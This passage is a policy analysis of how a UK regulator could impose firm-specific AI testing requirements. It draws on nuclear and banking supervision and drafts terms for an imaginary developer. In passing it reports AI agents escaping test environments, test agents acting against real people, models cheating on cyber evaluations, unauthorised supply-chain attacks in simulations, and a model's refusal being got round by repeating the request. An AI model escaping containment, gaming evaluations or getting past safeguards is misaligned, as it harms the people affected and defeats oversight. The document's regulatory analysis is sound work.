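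Section 166 of the same Act lets the PRA or the FCA obtain a report on a firm from an independent expert, and the 2024 Act gives the CMA a similar power. The PRA's annual report and the FCA's figures show roughly how often the two regulators use section 166.

| | PRA, 2024/25 | PRA, 2025/26 | FCA, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews commissioned | 28 | 14 | 31 |
| Reviews where the regulator hired the expert | 5 | 0 | 5 |
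| Total cost | £22.2 million (estimate) | £7.0 million (estimate) | £47.6 million for 19 completed reviews |
| Average cost | £0.8 million | £0.5 million | £2.5 million |

The numbers vary a lot from year to year. The PRA commissioned another four reviews between March and May 2026 and hired the expert itself for one of them, according to its *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*.

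In most of these cases, the firm under review hires the expert, which could tempt the expert to please its client. The FCA limits the problem by setting the scope of every review. An AI regulator should do at least that, and choosing the tester as well would be safer. It might not have many to choose from. Only 11 companies carried out the FCA's 31 reviews, and probably fewer organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly.

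Financial regulators also use two schemes closer to red teaming, CBEST and STAR-FS, in which testers imitate real attackers and try to break into a firm's systems. The PRA and the FCA publish the common findings from CBEST each year so that other firms can learn from them. Other developers could learn from AISI's results in the same way, without anyone publishing exactly how to defeat one company's safeguards.

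### Wyelands Bank

Close supervision does not always prevent serious breaches. In April 2023, the PRA censured Wyelands Bank, part of a business group called the GFG Alliance, for significant failings. It fined the bank's former chief executive, Iain Hunter, £118,808 in January 2024 and a former director, George Jay Hambro, £72,000 in April 2025. Hambro's failings concerned what the bank counted as capital, how it assessed large exposures (heavy lending to connected borrowers) and how it handled conflicts of interest with the rest of the group.

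These failings lasted from July 2017 to February 2020. The PRA could have imposed requirements on the bank at any time in those 31 months. In its account, the PRA blames the bank and its managers and does not say whether supervisors missed warning signs, but supervision did not prevent the breaches. Capital and exposure figures are based on the bank's own classifications, so errors in those classifications can mislead supervisors.

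An AI regulator that relied on developers' accounts of their own tests would have the same weakness. Wyelands began winding down in March 2020 and repaid its depositors at the PRA's direction, but such an AI regulator would have less chance to repair the damage, at least with open-weight models.

### A common minimum for every firm

| | Nuclear sites | Banks | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the regulator tailors anything | The firm needs a licence, with standard conditions | The firm needs permission and must follow common rules | An undesignated firm has no obligations under the regime |
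| Tailored detail | The operator's arrangements and ONR's decisions on them | Capital add-ons and other requirements | Conduct requirements |
| Who usually drafts the detail | The operator | The bank assesses its risks and the PRA sets the requirement | The CMA |

The digital markets law imposes no conduct requirements on a firm until officials designate it. This makes sense in competition policy, because most technology firms have no market power and it would be wasteful to give them all duties designed for Google. But it would be a serious defect in a safety law, because newcomers would start with no duties.

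A common minimum also lets a regulator act on failures it did not predict and has no special rule for. In July 2025 the PRA fined the London branch of Barents, a Luxembourg reinsurer, £1.785 million, partly because the firm had not prepared properly for British regulation after Brexit. Barents had broken general rules, including one that requires every firm to organise its affairs "responsibly and effectively".

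For AI, the common minimum could be short. Besides the general duty to allow testing, it might require every frontier developer to report new models and serious incidents to the regulator.

### The cost of supervising firms one by one

The PRA spent £350 million in 2025/26. It cut 55 posts that year, 4% of the total, which implies about 1,300 remained. ONR needed specialists in six engineering disciplines to assess the restart at Torness. At Sizewell B, it discussed the planned inspections with EDF more than six months before the shutdown began.

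| Body | Whom it supervises individually | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | About three dozen licensed sites | Mainly the firms it regulates |
| PRA | More than 800 firms or groups | The firms, through annual fees |
| CMA, under the 2024 Act | Two designated companies, Google and Apple | Designated firms, through a levy |
| AISI | Nobody, since it tests models by agreement | Taxpayers |

The government gave AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, £100 million in 2023, less than a third of what the PRA now spends each year. But AISI would have far fewer companies to supervise.

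The PRA spends an average of about £420,000 on each of the 836 firms or groups that received its 2025 survey, though it must spend much more on a large bank than on a credit union. Suppose an AI regulator spent ten times the average, or £4.2 million per developer, and supervised either 15 or 300 developers, numbers loosely based on estimates used in drafting the EU's safety chapter. Supervising 15 would cost £63 million a year, which the companies could easily afford between them. Supervising 300 would cost £1.26 billion, and the regulator would struggle to find enough qualified people whatever it paid. Firm-specific supervision is therefore affordable only if limited to the developers whose models are most dangerous.

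A regulator with too little money will also check firms less often. In 2026 the PRA moved to formal review meetings every two years for all firms, partly to save resources. A two-year interval may be reasonable for a building society, but it would be far too slow for an AI developer.

The costs to companies can also grow. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) summarises a government-commissioned review that criticised nuclear safety cases for becoming longer, more technical and more complex, and the whole sector for being too cautious about risk. In March 2026 the government committed to all 47 of the review's recommendations, including simpler safety cases and a single commission for nuclear decisions.

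This criticism points to a risk in the "adequate arrangements" approach. A company that has to persuade specialists that its own plan is good enough has a strong incentive to submit more documentation, and the specialists have little reason to ask for less. An AI regulator could counter this by asking for test results and access to the model rather than long written justifications.

### Whether AISI could do the technical work

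AISI already knows how to find out what an unreleased model can do, which is the skill a new regulator would find hardest to acquire. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) mentions a skills shortage across the nuclear industry, even though the industry has had decades to train people. A second British body recruiting AI testers would mostly take them from AISI.

Besides testing, a supervisor has to read each developer's reports, draft requirements, hear objections and defend decisions in court. AISI has not sought such powers, so the simplest arrangement would be a separate regulator that made the legal decisions and paid AISI to run the tests.

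Developers might become less open with AISI if its findings could lead to a fine. ONR's experience suggests that this problem is manageable. ONR advises companies in up to ten technical workshops before they apply for a licence, and it can still refuse the application. But a company that wants to run a reactor in Great Britain has to deal with ONR, while an AI developer can limit what it shows AISI or choose not to release a model in Britain.

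AISI would also need more independence. ONR is a statutory corporation, and the PRA can spend its fee income only on its own functions. AISI is part of the government, so ministers could cut its budget or discourage an awkward test during trade talks. A levy on developers and a legal duty to carry out the tests would make both harder.

Relying on one tester also risks delays. If the law had required AISI to approve each release, AISI's pause in testing after the July incidents would have held up every developer, including careful ones. The law would need to provide for a substitute tester or a time limit in such cases.

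### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nuclear engineers have accepted standards for much of what they inspect. ONR, for example, could compare the cracks at Torness with limits in an existing safety case. There is no agreed limit for how much hacking ability an AI model can safely have. Nuclear forecasts are uncertain too, and ONR still doubts EDF's predictions of cracking after decades of experience with graphite cores. But EDF was able to give a range that turned out to be right.

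EDF also can't move its Torness nuclear plant out of the UK, and ONR's inspectors can walk around it. British officials may be able to access an American model only over the internet, and only if the company or its government allows it.

Nuclear and financial regulators have some ways to deal with foreign suppliers. When a company orders major reactor parts before it has a licence, ONR usually asks it to include access for ONR's inspectors in its contracts, wherever the supplier is based. British hospitals or banks could similarly insist that an AI developer let AISI test a model before they bought it. This would give AISI some access without anyone having to order a foreign company to provide it, although a developer with few British customers could refuse.

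Financial regulators are also preparing to supervise "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury designates these suppliers, and the PRA expected the first designations later in 2026. An AI developer could qualify if enough banks depended on its model. But this regime, like the cyber security bill, deals with disruption to a service, so it would not cover a model that ran reliably but was capable of stealing from banks.

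The biggest difference is that a reactor needs permission before it can operate, whereas an AI developer in Britain can release a model unless somebody has a legal power to stop it. If ONR has doubts, the reactor stays off, which gives the operator a strong incentive to resolve them. Parliament could require a licence for frontier models, but it would have to accept long delays. Sizewell C got its site licence in May 2024, after two outstanding matters had held up the decision since 2022 (ONR, 2024). Even for a routine check, EDF planned to keep Torness's reactor off for 80 days. A model delayed that long might fall behind its competitors, whereas Torness can sell the same electricity when it restarts.

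## A testing requirement drafted for one AI developer

Larkfield, an AI company, and the British testing law that applies to it are both imaginary. Drafting a requirement for Larkfield shows which terms a regulator would need to write for one company and which could apply to all. The regulator would first have to bring Larkfield under the regime. The 2024 Act's turnover condition is a natural place to start because it can be checked against real developers.

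### Who would meet the turnover condition

Under section 7 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a group qualifies if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide (about $33 billion at $1.33 to the pound) or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA uses the latest 12 months for which it can estimate turnover, or the previous 12 months if turnover was higher then.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This was about 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue grew by about 144%. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The estimates below are calculated backwards from these growth rates, assuming that sales rose every quarter.

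| Developer | Estimated worldwide turnover, year to September 2026 | Above £25 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Far above £25 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | £26 billion to £29 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| OpenAI | £18 billion to £23 billion | No |
| Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models | Unknown, but surely far below OpenAI's | No |

OpenAI could still qualify through its British sales, which would need to be about 5% of its total. It will probably pass the worldwide threshold soon anyway.

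Whether Anthropic meets the threshold depends on the accounting method. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), reports that Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. If the CMA applied OpenAI's method to both companies, Anthropic might miss the threshold too.

The condition would also take effect too late. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's turnover in the year to March 2026 was no more than about £14 billion. In April, the company announced Mythos, the model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. A safety regulator using the worldwide threshold would have had no power over Anthropic then.

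Moonshot is the more worrying omission. People can download an open-weight model and run it without paying the developer, so the developer's sales are a poor measure of how many people use it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's on three new cyber ranges.

To be subject to conduct requirements under the 2024 Act, a developer would need entrenched market power as well as enough turnover. Mythos's lead is hard to describe as entrenched, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it in AISI's cyber tests within weeks of the Mythos announcement, according to The Decoder.

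### Compute, capability or the whole firm

A law could instead select developers by the computing power they use, by what their models can do, or by characteristics of the whole company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for using company characteristics. Their example is a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

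| Trigger | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Officials can apply it before anyone has tested the model | Small models that reason well, or many small models working together |
| Capability | It measures the danger directly | Models that nobody has tested |
| The whole firm's spending | It covers every model, internal use and security | Dangerous models that cost little to build |

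Computing power is an appealing basis for a threshold because regulators can track how much a company is using and roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be (Caputo 2025), but the prediction has become less reliable. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by "thinking" for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in an earlier California AI bill, which the governor vetoed shortly after o1's release.

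Agreeing on which computing to count is also hard. A developer may restart a failed training run or use one model to generate training data for another, and a law has to specify whether the extra computing counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that ignoring discarded work would let developers hide a substantial part of a model's development from regulators.

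Capability is closer to what a safety regulator cares about. The Center for Data Innovation wants American officials to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks, and to update that definition over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. This objection is strong if developers test their own models and much weaker if AISI tests them, but AISI needs access to a model before it can find anything.

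A threshold based on the whole firm's spending would solve this problem of access. The leading companies change less often than their models do, and officials would not have to decide whether a particular model was new. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, which they could use if a company split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold.

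Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is weakest on cheap models behind the frontier. They accept that these could become very dangerous as capabilities spread, and admit they have no very good answer. Britain would do better to use two stages. Any developer that spent more than a set amount would have to give AISI access, as part of a common minimum like those in banking and nuclear power. AISI's results would then determine which developers needed stricter terms. AISI could also bring in a smaller developer by testing a model that was already public.

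Larkfield would enter at the first stage. It spends £2 billion a year on AI research. Its turnover is £4 billion, £150 million of it in the UK, so it would fail both parts of the 2024 Act's turnover condition.

### The draft

Larkfield is based in California and has an office in London. It sells closed models to British banks and hospitals. AISI has found that Larkfield's models are unusually good at hacking, and in the past year the company's agents have twice left their test environment without permission. The regulator's hypothetical requirement for Larkfield has ten terms.

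| Term | Draft text | Common or specific |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective | AISI must be able to find out what Larkfield's models can do, and whether their safeguards hold, before they can cause serious harm | Common |
| 2. Access period | Larkfield gives AISI each new model 20 working days before anyone outside the company can use it | 10 days common, 10 more specific |
| 3. Model versions | AISI receives the version for release and one without cyber safeguards, both with the tools customers will get | Common |
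| 4. Risks tested | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and escape from test environments | The first three common, escape tests specific |
| 5. Tester | AISI runs the tests in a secure environment. If it cannot start within five working days, the regulator appoints a substitute | Common |
| 6. Updates | Larkfield gives AISI each update to a released model three working days before launch | Specific |
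| 7. Internal use | Larkfield gives AISI any unreleased model five working days before letting it act outside a closed environment without human approval for each step | Notice common, five-day wait specific |
| 8. Reporting | Larkfield reports incidents and near misses within 72 hours. AISI gives the regulator its results within two working days of finishing a test | Common |
| 9. Release | Larkfield can release the model after the access period. If AISI finds that it can break into well-defended networks unaided, the regulator can first set conditions | Common |
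| 10. Revision | AISI replaces a test once any developer's model passes it in four out of five runs. The regulator reviews the specific terms every year and after any serious incident | Common |

Six of the ten terms are the same for every developer, and three more have a common part. Only the term on updates is entirely specific to Larkfield. A requirement written for one company might therefore need only about a page of company-specific text, with the rest in a statute or in general rules.

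Larkfield would probably complain most about the 20 days. The figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice, and AISI has often worked faster. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network from 10 to 13 November 2026. But testers also need time to check the scores. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Larkfield would also need time to fix any problems AISI found. The regulator could reduce the period to the common 10 days if Larkfield's agents behaved well for a year.

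Term 3 includes customers' tools because a model can do more with good software around it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. Term 5's requirement for a secure environment would bind the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose own test agents acted against real people in July. AISI was comparing seven models on two networks at the time, so the danger was not confined to one developer's product.

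The wording of term 9 draws on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The regulator should copy such a definition into the requirement rather than just refer to a developer's safety framework, because the developer can rewrite its framework. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years.

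### A new model with much stronger cyber abilities

Suppose Larkfield's next model is as far ahead of its last one as GPT-6 Astra was of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models did on AISI's hardest cyber range. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

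| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful break-ins | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Median time | None | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | None | $429 | $168 |

No model had passed Zero Energy before two models passed it on every run. AISI had spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected it to last a lot longer. If a later model also passes on every run, the pass rate won't show whether that model is slightly or far better.

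The results may overstate or understate what the models can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. It also reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. AISI regards the Astra results as a minimum estimate of those models' abilities.

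Under the draft, Larkfield would hand over both versions of its model 20 working days before release. AISI would find that the model could break into Zero Energy, and the regulator could then set conditions under term 9, such as letting only approved security professionals use a version with fewer restrictions. According to Thesis9, OpenAI voluntarily did something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The event also exposes a flaw in term 10. AISI would have to replace Zero Energy once a model passed four runs out of five, but by then the range would already have lost much of its value. Changing the legal text might take a day, but building another range might take five months, during which the length of task that models can complete would roughly double on AISI's recent estimate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cut its estimate of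 the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

Term 10 would be better if it required AISI to start building the next range as soon as it opened the current one, with money from a levy on developers. AISI could also keep an old test useful by recording more than the pass rate. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time than GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less, so the test still showed a difference between them.

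Some tests can be refreshed more quickly than a whole network. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the software company noze, says the model scored 100% on one set of hacking problems but 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. Tests of other skills may not be saturated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on tests of evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

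A uniform duty would work about as well here as a firm-specific one if it required every developer to submit its models to AISI's current tests. The EU's duty is less reliable because it lets the developer choose the tests. Irregular, an outside tester, concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the model compromised a hardened network on every completed run. Both findings may be correct because the tests differed, but a developer that could choose its tester would have an obvious reason to prefer Irregular's finding.

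OpenAI did not take advantage of this. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in its own documents two weeks before AISI published its results. A general duty can therefore produce the right answer when the developer is careful. For this event, who chooses the test matters much more than whether the law names one company.

### A minor update between releases

Suppose Larkfield releases an update that lets its coding agent work for 20 hours at a time instead of four. The model's training has barely changed, and Larkfield calls the update minor.

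Such an update could still matter a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took 15.4 hours, so a four-hour limit would have stopped most of its attempts. AISI has also found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured ability. An update can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI found that, on one set of attempts to get round its models' cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, but a badly designed update could lower the refusal rate.

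Term 6 avoids any argument over whether the updated agent is a new model, because Larkfield would have to submit it either way. AISI would then have three working days to repeat the most relevant tests. This is practical because a dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000, and AISI could run them in parallel within a day or two. If the scores rose sharply, the regulator could treat the update as a new model and apply the full 20 days.

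The draft would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Without one, Larkfield would have to wait three days to repair a flaw even if criminals were already using it. AISI could test those fixes after release.

Under the EU's Code, Larkfield could argue that the updated model was "similarly safe or safer" than the last one and skip outside testing. A threshold based on training compute would not cover the change, because the extra computing happens when customers use the agent. If Parliament put term 6 in a uniform duty and 15 developers each released two updates a month, AISI would receive 360 updates a year and would have to examine most of them superficially or hire many more people. With a firm-specific term, the regulator can limit these checks to the few developers whose updates are most likely to be dangerous.

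Of the three events, this is the strongest case for tailoring. Tailoring depends on choosing the right developers, and AISI should occasionally check an update from a developer that isn't subject to the extra term.

### A model used only inside the company

In the third event, Larkfield trains a powerful model and decides not to sell it. It wants the model to write software and run experiments for its own researchers. A rule that takes effect before release would never apply to this model.

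Term 7 would apply as soon as Larkfield wanted to let the model act outside a closed environment without human approval for each step. AISI would then have five working days to test whether the model tried to escape or do anything else nobody had asked for. During that time, Larkfield's staff could keep using the model inside the closed environment. Even so, if Larkfield built one such model a month, the waits would total 60 working days a year, a significant delay for a company with close competitors.

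OpenAI already requires models to pass an evaluation before they are used internally, and it then monitors everything its agents do inside the company. Outside testers may still find problems that a developer's process has not removed. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, so an agent that writes code inside a company could do serious damage this way.

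The requirement's weak point is jurisdiction, because Larkfield's model would run in California and no one in Britain would use it. The regulator could make cooperation a condition of selling Larkfield's other models in the UK, but the company could decide to give up £150 million of British sales instead. Larkfield could also fail to mention the model, and AISI would then have to rely on a whistleblower or an incident that became public to learn about it.

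Of the uniform duties, California's comes closest to covering this event. But officials might not receive Larkfield's summary of the risks until three months after the model went into use, and they could not test the model themselves. The EU's Act may not cover the model at all.

All developers should have to give notice of internal use. The accidents of 2026 involved agents from more than one developer, and a regulator cannot write a firm-specific requirement for a model it does not know about. Larkfield's five-day wait is easier to justify as a firm-specific requirement, since its agents have already escaped twice.

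### An open-weight developer abroad

Openwell, another imaginary developer, publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. It has no British office, staff or paying customers. Its latest model is as good at hacking as Larkfield's was six months ago, and the regulator sends Openwell the same requirement.

| Term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Access before release | Fails if Openwell refuses, because it has no British business to lose |
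| Version without safeguards | Unnecessary after release, because AISI can remove the safeguards itself |
| Tests by AISI | Work once the model is public, without Openwell's help |
| Notice of updates | Mostly fails, because anyone can modify the model and publish the result |
| Notice of internal use | Fails if Openwell refuses |
| Incident reports | Mostly fail, because Openwell cannot see what people do with their copies |
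| Conditions on release | Fail, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Replacement of old tests | Works |

The remaining terms are those AISI can carry out alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests that AISI ran on open-weight models without using the developers' services. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI only had to repeat the request a few times to get it to comply.

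Developers sometimes make a model available shortly before they publish its weights, which leaves a short period for testing. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in October 2026 but did not publish its weights until November. Britain and the US had issued NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights. AISI could use this period to warn hospitals and banks, though it could not stop the weights' release. Openwell could eliminate this period by publishing the weights on the day it makes the model available.

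The regulator could put duties on British companies that host or resell Openwell's model. It could then fine companies that broke them, and the duties might keep an unsafe agent out of a bank, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from running a copy at home. A uniform duty has much the same problem. The EU's rules cover open-weight models and its market is larger, so Openwell would have more reason to cooperate, but the Commission can't recall downloaded copies either.

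Testing closed models provides a partial substitute. AISI's December results suggest that open-weight models still trail closed ones on cyber tasks by roughly four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the pattern continues, an open-weight model could break into Zero Energy between January and April 2027. British organisations could therefore use AISI's tests of Larkfield's models to estimate how long they had to prepare for Openwell's. This would help even if Openwell never replied to the regulator, though much less than stopping a dangerous release would.

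### Would the rules be unfair to Larkfield?

Larkfield would say that it had to wait 20 working days while a competitor waited 10. It could lose customers during the two extra weeks, and the delay might do little for safety if the competitor's model was just as dangerous. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos so quickly that stricter rules for Anthropic alone would soon have been hard to defend.

The regulator could answer much of this complaint by publishing the criteria for each extra term. Any developer whose model reached the same score on AISI's tests would then face the same conditions, from the day of the result. Larkfield could check that its rivals faced the same standard. By contrast, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases on unspecified criteria, which leaves a company unable to tell whether officials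 are treating it fairly.

If the same criteria applied to every company, terms that depended on capability would become common rules with a higher threshold, and only terms based on a company's products or safety record would remain specific to it. This would be an improvement, because Larkfield's escape tests are easier to defend than a longer wait for an ability that three other companies also have.

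But terms based on a safety record can penalize companies for reporting incidents. The regulator knows about Larkfield's two escapes because Larkfield reported them. A competitor that hid five would face fewer tests. Inspections of test logs and heavy penalties for hiding incidents would help. The regulator could also drop an extra term sooner when a company had reported the problem promptly. Some unfairness would remain, because officials will never find every hidden incident.

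### Would Larkfield end up writing its own rules?

Larkfield's staff would meet the regulator many times a year. They would know more about their models than the officials did, and some of those officials might hope to work for Larkfield later. Over time the regulator could start to see problems as the company does, which political scientists call regulatory capture. This can happen without corruption, through concessions that each look sensible, such as three fewer days of testing or a narrower definition of an update. The CMA made one such concession when Google persuaded it to drop an independent audit of its search controls.

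The best protection is to limit what Larkfield can negotiate. It could argue about the extra 10 days, the escape tests, the checks on updates and the wait before internal use, but it could not negotiate the common terms, which Parliament or a general rule would fix for everyone. Even if Larkfield won every argument, AISI would receive two versions of each new model 10 working days before release.

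The regulator should also publish each change to Larkfield's terms and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Using the same tests across developers would make these decisions easier to judge. If Larkfield's model scored higher than a competitor's but Larkfield had easier terms, researchers and rival companies could ask why. They should be able to challenge the decision in court, as interested parties can under the 2024 Act.

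The same objection applies more strongly to American proposals for an AI self-regulatory organisation, because the industry would help to run the body that wrote its rules. An article in Lawfare argues that careful design can limit capture by having a government agency supervise the organisation and allowing appeals to the agency and then to the courts. Britain could similarly have AISI check the regulator by publishing a short opinion whenever the regulator relaxed a test against AISI's advice. AISI would need more independence from ministers for this to be an effective check.

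Uniform duties are open to lobbying too. New York's governor negotiated much lower penalties in the RAISE Act before signing it. But that happened once, in a public process that journalists could follow. Larkfield could ask for a small change every month, and few outsiders would notice. Of all the safeguards, the regulator should therefore be least willing to give up the public record of changes, even when Larkfield says publishing them would reveal commercial secrets.
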